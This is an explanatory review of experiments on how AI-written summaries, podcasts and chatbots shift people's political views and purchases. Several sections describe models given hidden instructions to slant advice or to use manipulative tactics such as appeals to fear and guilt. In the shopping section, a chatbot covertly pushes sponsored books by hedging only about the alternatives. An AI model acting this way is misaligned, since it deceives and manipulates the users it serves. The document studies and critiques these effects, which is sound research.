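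A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

The two summaries on fluoridation show how much the selection of facts can differ. One cited a reduction in tooth decay of about 25% and savings of $20 for every $1 spent. The other listed joint damage, fractures and lower IQ scores in children. Several of these harms come from excess fluoride, as the summary mentioned, but it introduced them all as risks of "water fluoridation". A reader could easily conclude that ordinary tap water causes them.

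Participants then gave their attitudes, intentions and policy views on six-point scales. The table shows the differences from the control group, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Positive numbers mean people became more favourable to the product or practice.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +7.5 | −8.0 |
| Intention to use or consume it | +2.9 (not significant) | −6.9 |
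| Policy views | +1.3 (not significant) | −6.8 |

Xu and colleagues found that harm summaries changed all three outcomes, while benefit summaries changed only attitudes. However, when they compared the sizes of the two effects directly, the differences could have been due to chance, so warnings may not work better than praise.

According to the researchers, the summaries contained only information already in the search results. The number of new facts therefore cannot explain these shifts, although it may explain much of the persuasion in long conversations. The summary may have worked by repeating one side's points, suggesting which points mattered, or saving people the effort of reading the rest. No group saw a summary of both sides, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the one-sided selection from the effect of having a summary at all.

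The experiment also did not test true statements alone. Some of the pages contained false information, which the researchers corrected afterwards. Other statements were true only in a narrow sense. The harm summary on genetically modified food included the claim that "there are fears" about damage to human DNA, which is accurate if anyone has such fears, even groundless ones.

The summary's position affected attitudes but had no reliable effect on intentions or policy views. A harm summary at the top of the page lowered attitudes by about 5 points more than one in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Even in the middle of the page, both kinds of summary left average attitudes 5 or 6 points away from the control group's. Moving summaries down the page would therefore probably weaken their influence without removing it.

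Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on those who generally trusted AI. But the researchers measured familiarity after people saw the page, so the page could have affected their answers.

About a fifth of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether their page had contained an AI summary. Leaving them out did not change the main results.

Participants could not click on the results, and they had not chosen the topic. Outside an experiment, some people would check the sources and might discover what the summary left out, but others would read only the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it.

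### Search results and podcasts

AI tools can also turn sources into audio. Google's NotebookLM produces podcasts in which two artificial voices discuss documents the user supplies. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, tested how these podcasts and search pages affect opinions when people use one after the other. They recruited Americans through an online panel and analysed data from 483 of them. Each person got information on one of six topics, including abortion, gun control and whether obesity is a disease.

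Half of the participants started with the search page and half with the podcast. Both sources took the same approach to a statement such as "Obesity is a disease", either supporting it, opposing it or balancing the two sides. Participants rated their agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale at the start, after the first source and after the second.

The researchers slanted the search pages only by changing the ranking of results. Every page had the same mix of ten results, five on each side, so the pages tested the effect of order. To slant the podcasts, the researchers told NotebookLM to focus on the sources that held one view, which mainly tested the effect of selecting sources.

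The table compares the change in opinion after each slanted source with the change after its balanced version, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Source | Supporting version | Opposing version |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, heard first | +0.64 | −0.44 |
| Podcast, heard second | +0.17 | −0.51 |
| Search page, seen first | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Search page, seen second | −0.28 | −0.17 |

Only +0.64 and −0.51 are statistically significant, and they equal about 11 and 9 points on a 0–100 scale. All four podcast results are in the direction of the podcast's slant, compared with only one of the four search results. This suggests that leaving out one side has a larger effect than ranking it lower.

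The evidence is weak, however. One of eight comparisons could easily reach significance by chance, and the interval for the largest effect runs from 0.02 to 1.25. The podcasts were also spoken and conversational, and people had to listen to them in order, whereas they could skim the search pages.

The data do not support the paper's main conclusion that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. The significant difference between the two groups existed before anyone had seen or heard the sources, so the order of the sources cannot have caused it. The order did not significantly affect how much people changed afterwards. About 41% of each group ended with the opinion they had started with.

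### Default slant in history summaries

In both of these experiments, the researchers asked for one-sided material. A default slant is one that nobody asked for and that comes from the model's training. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether such a slant affects readers. Yale University publicised this experiment as evidence of influence without intent.

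The researchers chose two events that most Americans know little about. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of protests in 1968 in which students demanded courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities.

A sample of 1,912 people, selected to resemble the US population, read summaries of both events. A computer randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

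- text from Wikipedia
- a default summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher
- a GPT-4o summary with a liberal slant
- a GPT-4o summary with a conservative slant

The researchers produced the slanted summaries by first giving the model a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The answer scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

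| Summary | Average opinion, 1 to 5 | Difference from Wikipedia, in points out of 100 | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +2.5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +5.3 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −2.8 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the default effect is only barely so. If the four groups were equal in size, its confidence interval would run from just above 0 to about 5 points. Karell, the study's senior author, said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He suspects that the effect depended on choosing obscure events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed anyone's views.

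The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by between 4 and 5 points each. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved by about 4 points. The default version had no significant effect in any group. This is consistent with the overall result, because each group contained only some of the readers, which made its estimate less precise. But it means the experiment cannot show whose opinions the default slant changed.

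Shu and colleagues trace the slant to the model's training, where biases can enter at several stages, either by accident or because a developer wants them. They found that GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Removing the instruction to act as a historian did not change this.

The same slant might explain why the conservative version persuaded fewer people. If GPT-4o leans left by default, an instruction to write as a conservative conflicts with its training and may produce a less convincing text. Alternatively, liberals and moderates may have resisted a text they disagreed with. But conservatives did not resist the liberal version, so liberals and moderates would have to be more resistant to opposing views than conservatives are.

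Two events and one model are a narrow basis for claims about AI in general. The model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and other companies' models may lean differently. The amount of slant may also depend on the subject, since a summary of a strike leaves more room for political framing than a summary of a chemical reaction.

### Whether Wikipedia is neutral

GPT-4o's default summaries moved readers 2.5 points further left than Wikipedia's text did, but this difference doesn't show which text was fairer. If Wikipedia's text leaned right, the default summary could be the neutral one, and if it leaned left, GPT-4o's slant is larger than the experiment suggests.

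The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it did not measure how far Wikipedia itself moved people. Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, on the liberal side of the midpoint, but Americans may already have held such views on strikes and school curricula. Even a control group would not establish what is neutral, because an accurate account of a strike over low pay might, without being slanted, make readers more sympathetic to strikers by telling them something relevant.

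The two slanted versions can be compared with each other, without Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote both, and their readers ended up about 8 points apart, which is good evidence that framing alone can shift opinions while the facts remain accurate. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is 3.52. Readers of the default summary averaged 0.05 or 0.06 above that, and Wikipedia readers averaged about the same distance below it, so by this measure the two texts lean about equally far in opposite directions. But the midpoint is not a reliable definition of neutrality either, especially if GPT-4o follows liberal instructions more effectively than conservative ones.

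The texts may also have differed in ways unrelated to politics. Many volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, while a chatbot produces a single smooth account. If smoother writing is more persuasive, style could account for part of the 2.5 points.

Wikipedia is a better baseline for studying what happens when people start asking a chatbot about history instead of looking it up in an encyclopaedia, since it only has to be what they would otherwise have read. Chatbots and encyclopaedias may also become harder to tell apart. After the experiment, Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by its chatbot Grok.

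### Summaries of product reviews

When people shop, the original review can serve as a baseline, because a summary of it should match the reviewer's opinion. In an experiment by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 70 people considered products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary and in 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

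The university describes this as being "32% more likely" to buy. The gap is 32 percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60%.

The researchers picked summaries that had greatly changed the tone of the original reviews, so the examples were not typical. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes the originals as very positive or very negative. But Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they used summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore compared neutral or negative reviews with wrongly favourable summaries, and a large gap would be expected. It shows that a distorted summary can change what people say they would buy, but not that AI summaries generally make products more appealing.

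Such distortions were rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the same paper, reports how four models changed the tone of 1,000 electronics reviews when summarizing them. Only about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6 to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by the fourth.

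If a wrongly positive summary raises purchases by 32 points but only 4% of summaries are wrongly positive, the average increase across all summaries is about 1.3 points. Summaries that toned down praise would offset some or all of that increase.

The researchers also report that about 26.5% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original. This figure combines product reviews with news interviews, and the rate for reviews alone was about 22%. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and its summary were independent, at least one of the two labels would be wrong about 15% of the time, which is roughly the rate of change found for three of the six models. The mistakes are probably not independent, because a review that is hard to classify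 is likely to have a summary that is hard to classify too. Even so, some of the apparent changes must be labelling errors.

One peer reviewer objected that the study did not include human summaries, so it cannot show whether people would have distorted the reviews less. Alessa and colleagues accept this but argue that companies need more summaries than humans could write, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable. None of the models was among the most capable when the paper came out. But the two the researchers added last, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, changed the sentiment of reviews more often than three of the four original models, so newer models do not necessarily distort less.

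Amazon's AI summaries condense many reviews into one paragraph, and shoppers can also read the reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues studied this situation in a preregistered experiment with 278 Americans, who considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants saw the product description, then the AI summary and some customer reviews in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers created negative summaries by reversing the wording of positive ones, for example by changing "fast" autofocus to "slow". The experiment therefore tested opposite claims about a product, not different selections of true claims.

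The summary and the customer reviews both moved opinions in the expected direction, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When they disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. The order mattered most. Whichever source came first set people's opinion, and only the reviews could change it afterwards. Position had only a modest effect in the search experiment, perhaps because the summary and the results were on the same page and people gave their opinion once, at the end. Rating a product after reading the first source may commit people to a view.

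Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even in cases where the summary had influenced them more.

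## Information and advice from models told to favour a side

The company behind a chatbot cannot easily make the model's default slant favour one particular policy or product. Hidden instructions make this much easier, because anyone who builds a chatbot on an existing model can write a system prompt in a few minutes that secretly tells it to favour one side. The user may only want to know how a voting system works or which novel to read next.

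### How a hidden instruction works

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave people slanted versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and told them to use it to learn about a topic. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage in a few US states that is harder to end by divorce. A conversation about it involved four steps:

1. The deployer, in this case the research team, writes the instruction. The liberal version told the model to respond as "a radical left US Democrat" who opposes covenant marriage. It also told the model to be brief, to avoid the first person and not to use words such as "Democrat" or "liberal".
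2. The user types a question, such as "What is covenant marriage?" The software puts the instruction in front of the question and sends both to the model.
3. The model writes an answer that fits both. It can define the term correctly and then dwell on the drawbacks.
4. The user sees the question and the answer, but not the instruction. They also have no way of seeing how the model would have answered without it.

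The researchers tried several wordings to find one that produced a strong bias without making it obvious. The bias was less obvious with "radical" than with "far right".

In one published conversation, a Republican asked the conservative version about multifamily zoning, which allows buildings such as apartment blocks, and soon said they probably supported it. The model agreed that it could help renters, but added that some people argue it leads to overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. When the participant suggested that expensive apartments might not cause these problems, the model replied that opponents think they would. The participant said the model had made "some great points" and moved from "agree" to "strongly disagree". The model's answers were slanted, but they looked like a report of a debate because they attributed the objections to other people.

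### Questions about unfamiliar topics

The experiment had 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans. A computer assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the model. Everyone discussed two obscure topics, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives do, and rated their agreement with a statement about each topic before and after discussing it.

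Most people used the model like a search engine. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and common follow-ups asked for its pros and cons. Only about 6% of participants wanted the model's opinion.

The table shows the odds of a larger move in the conservative direction, compared with people who used the neutral version. A number above 1 means a version moved people to the right, and a number below 1 means it moved them to the left. Each number is e raised to a coefficient from the paper's regression, so a coefficient of 1.42 gives odds of about 4.1.

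| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

All five significant effects are in the direction of the hidden instruction, and three of them involve people whose party was on the other side. But the groups were small, so the effect sizes are uncertain. For example, the interval around 4.1 runs from about 2 to 8.

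The liberal version did not increase support for the liberal topics, probably because the neutral version had already raised support in both parties and left little room for a further increase. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no party line to follow on such obscure questions. For example, a conservative who learns about the Lacey Act of 1900, an environmental law, may like it because it punishes criminals.

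A more recent preregistered experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), studied attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates and their vote passes to their next choice if their favourite is eliminated. Participants got AI search answers that were for or against the system, in a neutral or very flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. Every group got slanted information, so the measured effect of slant is the difference between two opposite slants. The difference between a slanted answer and a fair one would probably be smaller.

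People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the flattery, which fits the idea that models have most influence on topics that are new to people. Those who tend to see machines as objective were more affected by the slant, but people who trusted AI more beforehand were less affected. In Xu and colleagues' search experiment, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were more affected by summaries of benefits. General trust in AI therefore doesn't seem to reliably predict who is vulnerable.

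### Advice on a budget

In Fisher and colleagues' second task, the same participants played a city mayor dividing extra money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, the model commented on it, and they could discuss it with the model before making a final decision. Hidden instructions told the liberal version to favour more money for education and welfare, and the conservative version to favour more for public safety and veterans.

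The table shows how the budgets changed when people used a version that opposed their own party, in percentage points of the total.

| Area | Democrats, conservative version | Republicans, liberal version |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

On average, both groups moved about 8% of the budget to the other party's priorities. These are before-and-after changes. Compared with the neutral version, the changes were significant for education and veterans among Democrats, and for education and public safety among Republicans.

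People treated the model more like an adviser in this task. About 48% asked for its opinion on the budget, while 20% asked for facts. They knew they were getting advice but didn't know that someone had decided in advance what the advice would be.

The researchers used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in these conversations. The mix of techniques in the slanted versions did not differ significantly from that in the neutral one, though the difference was close to significant. The versions differed more clearly in emphasis. For example, the conservative version focused more on security and the liberal version more on fairness. Software that looks for suspicious techniques could therefore miss this kind of slant.

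### People who noticed the slant

When asked after both tasks, 54% of the participants who had used a slanted version of the model said it was definitely or probably biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how far these people and the rest of that group moved, and conclude that recognising the bias did not protect them.

The test was not well suited to finding such protection. The researchers' equation used a single term for noticing the slant, which measured whether people who noticed ended up further left or right than those who didn't. If noticing halved the influence of both slanted versions, people who noticed the liberal slant would end up further right than those who missed it, and people who noticed the conservative slant would end up further left. These differences would largely cancel out, so the equation would show almost no effect. Noticing was also not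 random. The most heavily slanted conversations were probably the easiest to spot, and may also have been the most persuasive.

Fisher and colleagues also report that knowing more about AI may reduce the influence of a biased model, and they recommend education as a defence. Their strongest evidence is that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved further left on the conservative topics. But the equation again did not separate the versions of the model. Someone who used the liberal version and moved further left moved in the direction the model was secretly told to favour, so this result does not show that knowledge protects people.

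### Resistance on a familiar issue

People have firmer views on military spending than on covenant marriage, and some argued back when a chatbot disagreed with them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations between 336 Americans and three versions of a GPT-4 model. Hidden instructions told one version to argue for a smaller defence budget, one to argue for a larger one and one to stay neutral. Both persuasive versions were supposed to appeal to fiscal conservatism (a preference for careful spending and low deficits) without naming it.

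Participants rated how much they wanted to spend on defence from 1 to 8. The average rose by 0.18 with the version that argued for more spending and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.43, or about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell by 0.44 with the version that argued for cuts, which was not significantly different from the fall with the neutral version.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot's position when its values clashed with theirs. They say over half of liberals resisted the version that favoured more spending, and a third of conservatives resisted the one that favoured less. The table compares these groups with people of the same politics who used the neutral version.

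| Participants | Version | Wanted more spending afterwards | No change | Wanted less spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| Liberals | For more spending | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| Conservatives | For less spending | 34% | 43% | 23% |

Most of the liberals who "resisted" kept the same rating. Of the 62 liberals, 7 moved away from the chatbot's position, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral version, and 23 moved towards it. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 moved away from the position of the version told to favour cuts, and 9 of 35 moved the same way with the neutral version, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that many people were not persuaded, but not that the chatbots backfired.

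Even these comparisons are uncertain. In the neutral group, more people raised their rating than lowered it, yet the published average fell by 0.25. The spread of ratings reported in the paper is too small for both to be true. The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited, because of connection problems, too few messages or an unfinished survey, so it could understate the resistance.

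The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether framing alone can influence people, with the facts held constant. But the instructions also told two of the versions to be persuasive and the third not to be, so framing was not the only difference.

### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Deployers can explicitly tell a model to manipulate people, and Akbulut and colleagues tested whether doing so makes the model more effective. They gave two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told one of them to use specific manipulative tactics. They didn't mention these tactics to the other version, and told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.

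About a third of the 10,101 participants, spread over three countries, used each version, and the rest read the slanted information cards. The study covered three kinds of decision:

- In the policy experiments, participants learned about a national issue, and could then offer to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus.
- In the finance experiments, they thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake bonus money on their choice.
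- In the health experiments, they thought they were testing a health platform. They chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial.

The researchers used an AI system to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on other groups, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the version given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate.

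Using the tactics more than three times as often did not clearly make the model more persuasive. In the policy experiments, both versions changed beliefs and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Neither version had a clear effect on donations.

The results were more mixed for the other decisions. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing preferences in finance and at reversing their preferences in health. But in finance the two versions were about equally good at reversing preferences and at getting people to stake their bonus. The researchers did not count tactics in these conversations, so it is unclear whether tactics explain the differences.

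The rate of manipulation did not predict its effect, perhaps partly because some tactics work and others put people off. In the policy conversations, participants moved less towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or tried to make them distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations. A model may try guilt after a participant has refused to change their mind, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

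About 70% of the responses from the version told to manipulate contained none of the eight tactics, so both groups mostly read ordinary one-sided arguments. The count did not include one-sided selection of facts, which could account for much of the persuasion in both groups. A model can therefore use few of these tactics and still give unfair advice.

The health results also show that a hidden goal does not guarantee influence. The version that was not told to manipulate strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it was given. Participants found it more repetitive and less helpful than in the other experiments. The cards may also have been unusually convincing because they presented the information as reviews from other people.

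### Shopping with a sponsored assistant

A company that runs a shopping assistant could make money by secretly favouring some products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, expecting to receive a copy.

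Some people used an ordinary search page. Others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each request, the chatbot retrieved five suitable books, and the software secretly marked one of them at random as sponsored. One in five books on the search page was also sponsored, and these appeared at the top.

The researchers compared several ways of promoting the sponsored books. One chatbot only listed them first, another had a hidden instruction to push people strongly towards them, and a third had to do so without being noticed. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of their answers that were correct, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

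| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by another 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly. The chatbot was almost as persuasive with a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning as without them.

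Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% of those who used the subtle one. Most of those who noticed bias could also identify the sponsored books, so the low detection scores mainly reflect people who noticed none.

Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to label how the chatbots had described each book. The persuasive chatbot praised almost every sponsored book highly, and wrote an average of 67 more words about the sponsored book than about the alternatives. It also often said that the sponsored book suited the user's tastes. It gave the other books more caveats and warnings, or described them flatly, with no reason to read them. Clearly false claims were rare.

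Playing down the alternatives was more closely linked to people choosing the sponsored book than praising it was. People were about 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when a chatbot attached caveats only to the other books than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the other books and 12 points for personal recommendations of the sponsored one. These are only correlations, but they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that hedged answers persuade less than neutral ones. A shopping assistant can use this effect by hedging only about the products it isn't promoting.

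The hidden instruction also told the models that participants had agreed to be deceived. Some models might be less likely to follow such an instruction from a real shop that could not truthfully say this.

To see how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. Among those who had used the persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points from roughly 38%, so about one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up. Among those who had used the search page, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could be chance.

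Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because most people who had kept their book stood by it even after learning the truth. But most participants in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, which suggests that few felt strongly about it. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from titles that suited the request, so on average they were as good as the others. People who followed the chatbot's advice therefore lost little and had little reason to change their minds. They might react differently if a seller paid to promote a worse or more expensive product.

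## What asking for balance changes

A user who worries about hidden slant can ask a chatbot to set out both sides of a question without arguing for either. Their opinion will probably still move, though by less than if the model had openly tried to persuade them. None of the experiments discussed here tested this directly, by randomly assigning some people to ask for a balanced briefing and others to ask an ordinary question. The answer therefore rests on four studies in which the model gave both sides or had no side to argue. From the most to the least similar to a request for balance, they are:

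1. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that answered each point with one argument for it and one against.
2. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested a voice assistant with no assigned side.
3. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested six chatbots as discussion partners.
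4. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, compared chatbots with search engines as ways to research political topics.

### A chatbot that gives both sides

Song and colleagues had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each person exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Of those who used the balanced version, 31% changed their stance, compared with 59% for the version that always disagreed with the user and 33% for the one that always agreed. Only the difference between the balanced and disagreeing versions was statistically significant.

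Every group talked with a chatbot, so some of the 31% might have changed their stance just by thinking about the question for a few minutes. The count also includes people who went from "agree" to "not sure", and it ignores direction. If equal numbers moved each way, the balanced chatbot had no net effect on the group's opinion. The experiment suggests that hearing both sides changes fewer minds than hearing constant disagreement, but it doesn't suggest that a balanced chatbot pushes people towards one side.

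Participants trusted the balanced version more than the one that disagreed with them. The trust questions included whether the chatbot seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda. A user who asks for balance may therefore face less pressure but also be less wary.

### Conversations with no side to argue

Frantzi and colleagues measured the direction of the change. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or "gone too far". Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version had instructions to hold the first view, another had instructions to hold the second, and a third had no assigned side. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. The table shows the shifts relative to the control group, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

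| Model's assigned view | Shift in opinion | Conversations in which the model offered new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" | 98% |
| None | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" | 73% |
| Too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" | 88% |

The model with no assigned side moved people about as far as the "too far" version did, but in the opposite direction. Its effect is significant but imprecise, with an interval from about 1 to 6 points. People who began closer to "too far" moved more.

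Frantzi and colleagues suspect that training gave the model a default slant. They also acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far", and that people may have given the answer they thought more socially acceptable. The control group does not rule out that last explanation, because its members spoke to a recorder and had no conversation partner to please. The study covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

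Participants rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, although the measured shifts in opinion differed, so their impressions were a poor guide to the model's influence. The version with no assigned side flattered people or avoided challenging them in 98% of its conversations. Participants enjoyed these conversations more, but their opinions did not change more. This comparison is weak because so few conversations lacked this behaviour.

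Hewitt and colleagues ran a far broader study, with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals on 12 topics. The proposals included paying every adult $1,000 a month and ending emissions from coal by 2035. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest talked with a model about travel. The researchers gave the models only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners.

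About 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 9 points out of 100 on general political questions and 13 points on questions about AI policy. These averages count movement in either direction and do not subtract the changes in the control group, so they are not comparable to the 3.7-point net shift in the feminism study.

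### Looking up facts

A survey of 2,499 UK adults by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that up to 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to find political information around the 2024 general election. Of those who did, 62% thought the chatbots were politically neutral.

In the main experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. The other two topics served as a control. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false.

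Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by similar amounts with chatbots and search. On the statistical model's scale, the effect of research was 0.26 and the difference between the two tools was 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13).

The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To support equivalence, their interval would have to fit inside that range, but they take the result as support because the interval contains the whole range. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with chatbots being better by half of the total effect or worse by a third of it.

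Doing research also increased agreement with progressive views and reduced agreement with conservative ones, again about equally for chatbots and web search. This shift may reflect the facts people found, or a lean that websites and chatbots share. A shift in one direction after a neutral request is therefore not enough to show that a bias specific to the chatbot caused it.

In a further study with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to persuade or flatter users made no clear difference to what they believed. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so any effects of promoting true and false statements would largely cancel out.

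### Equal numbers of unequal arguments

Asking for both sides makes open advocacy less likely and should ensure that each side appears. The model still determines which arguments to include, how strong to make them and how to word them. In an invented example, a town is considering closing its high street to cars, and a resident asks a chatbot for a balanced briefing. The table shows the briefing's six claims and how many points each would move an average reader.

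| For closing the street | Effect | Against closing the street | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries fell by a third in a similar town | +4 | Some drivers would be unhappy | −1 |
| Shop sales there rose by 8% | +3 | Parking might become harder | −1 |
| Air pollution there fell by a fifth | +2 | Critics have questioned the cost | −1 |
| Total | +9 | Total | −3 |

If the effects simply add up, the net push is 9 − 3 = 6 points in favour of closing the street. Each side has three claims, and all six can be true, but one side has measured results while the other has complaints and a claim hedged with "might". In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, hedged answers moved people less than plain ones, so hedging only one side would tilt a briefing even if the evidence were equally strong.

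Suppose that in the similar town, ambulances also took two minutes longer to reach patients and bus journeys took ten minutes longer, and that these facts would move readers by 4 and 3 points. If the model had included them instead of the unhappy drivers and the cost, the claims against would total 8 points and the net push would fall to 1. The resident cannot tell from the first briefing that stronger objections existed.

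But without such problems, the first briefing might be a fair account of lopsided evidence, and a reader who moved by 6 points would then be responding sensibly. The shift is the same size in both cases, so it cannot show whether the briefing was fair.

The resident could ask for the strongest arguments on each side, which addresses the problem more directly than asking for an equal number from each. None of the four studies tested such a request, and the model would still determine which arguments count as strong. Asking another company's chatbot may not help much either, because Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models they tested affected opinions.

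People also disagree about whose views a balanced answer should include. Some of the proposals in *DeliberationBench* were about this, such as whether chatbots should draw on international organisations or organisations in the user's own country when they explain the trade-offs of an issue. Two briefings could draw on different organisations and both could be described as balanced.

Framing is common even when users only want information or advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* found it in 34% of the models' replies in simulated conversations, compared with about 5% of popular human comments on the same questions on Reddit. An AI system labelled the text, and the study did not measure whether the framing favoured one side. The plain style of a typical briefing may also influence readers. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) suggests that the detached, factual manner of commercial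 chatbots could be persuasive because people see facts and numbers as objective.

### Rewriting a post without changing its meaning

A separate question is whether a model can stay neutral when told to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, tested a similar instruction. It asked nine models to improve social media posts or turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics, and explicitly told them to preserve the voice and meaning of the original.

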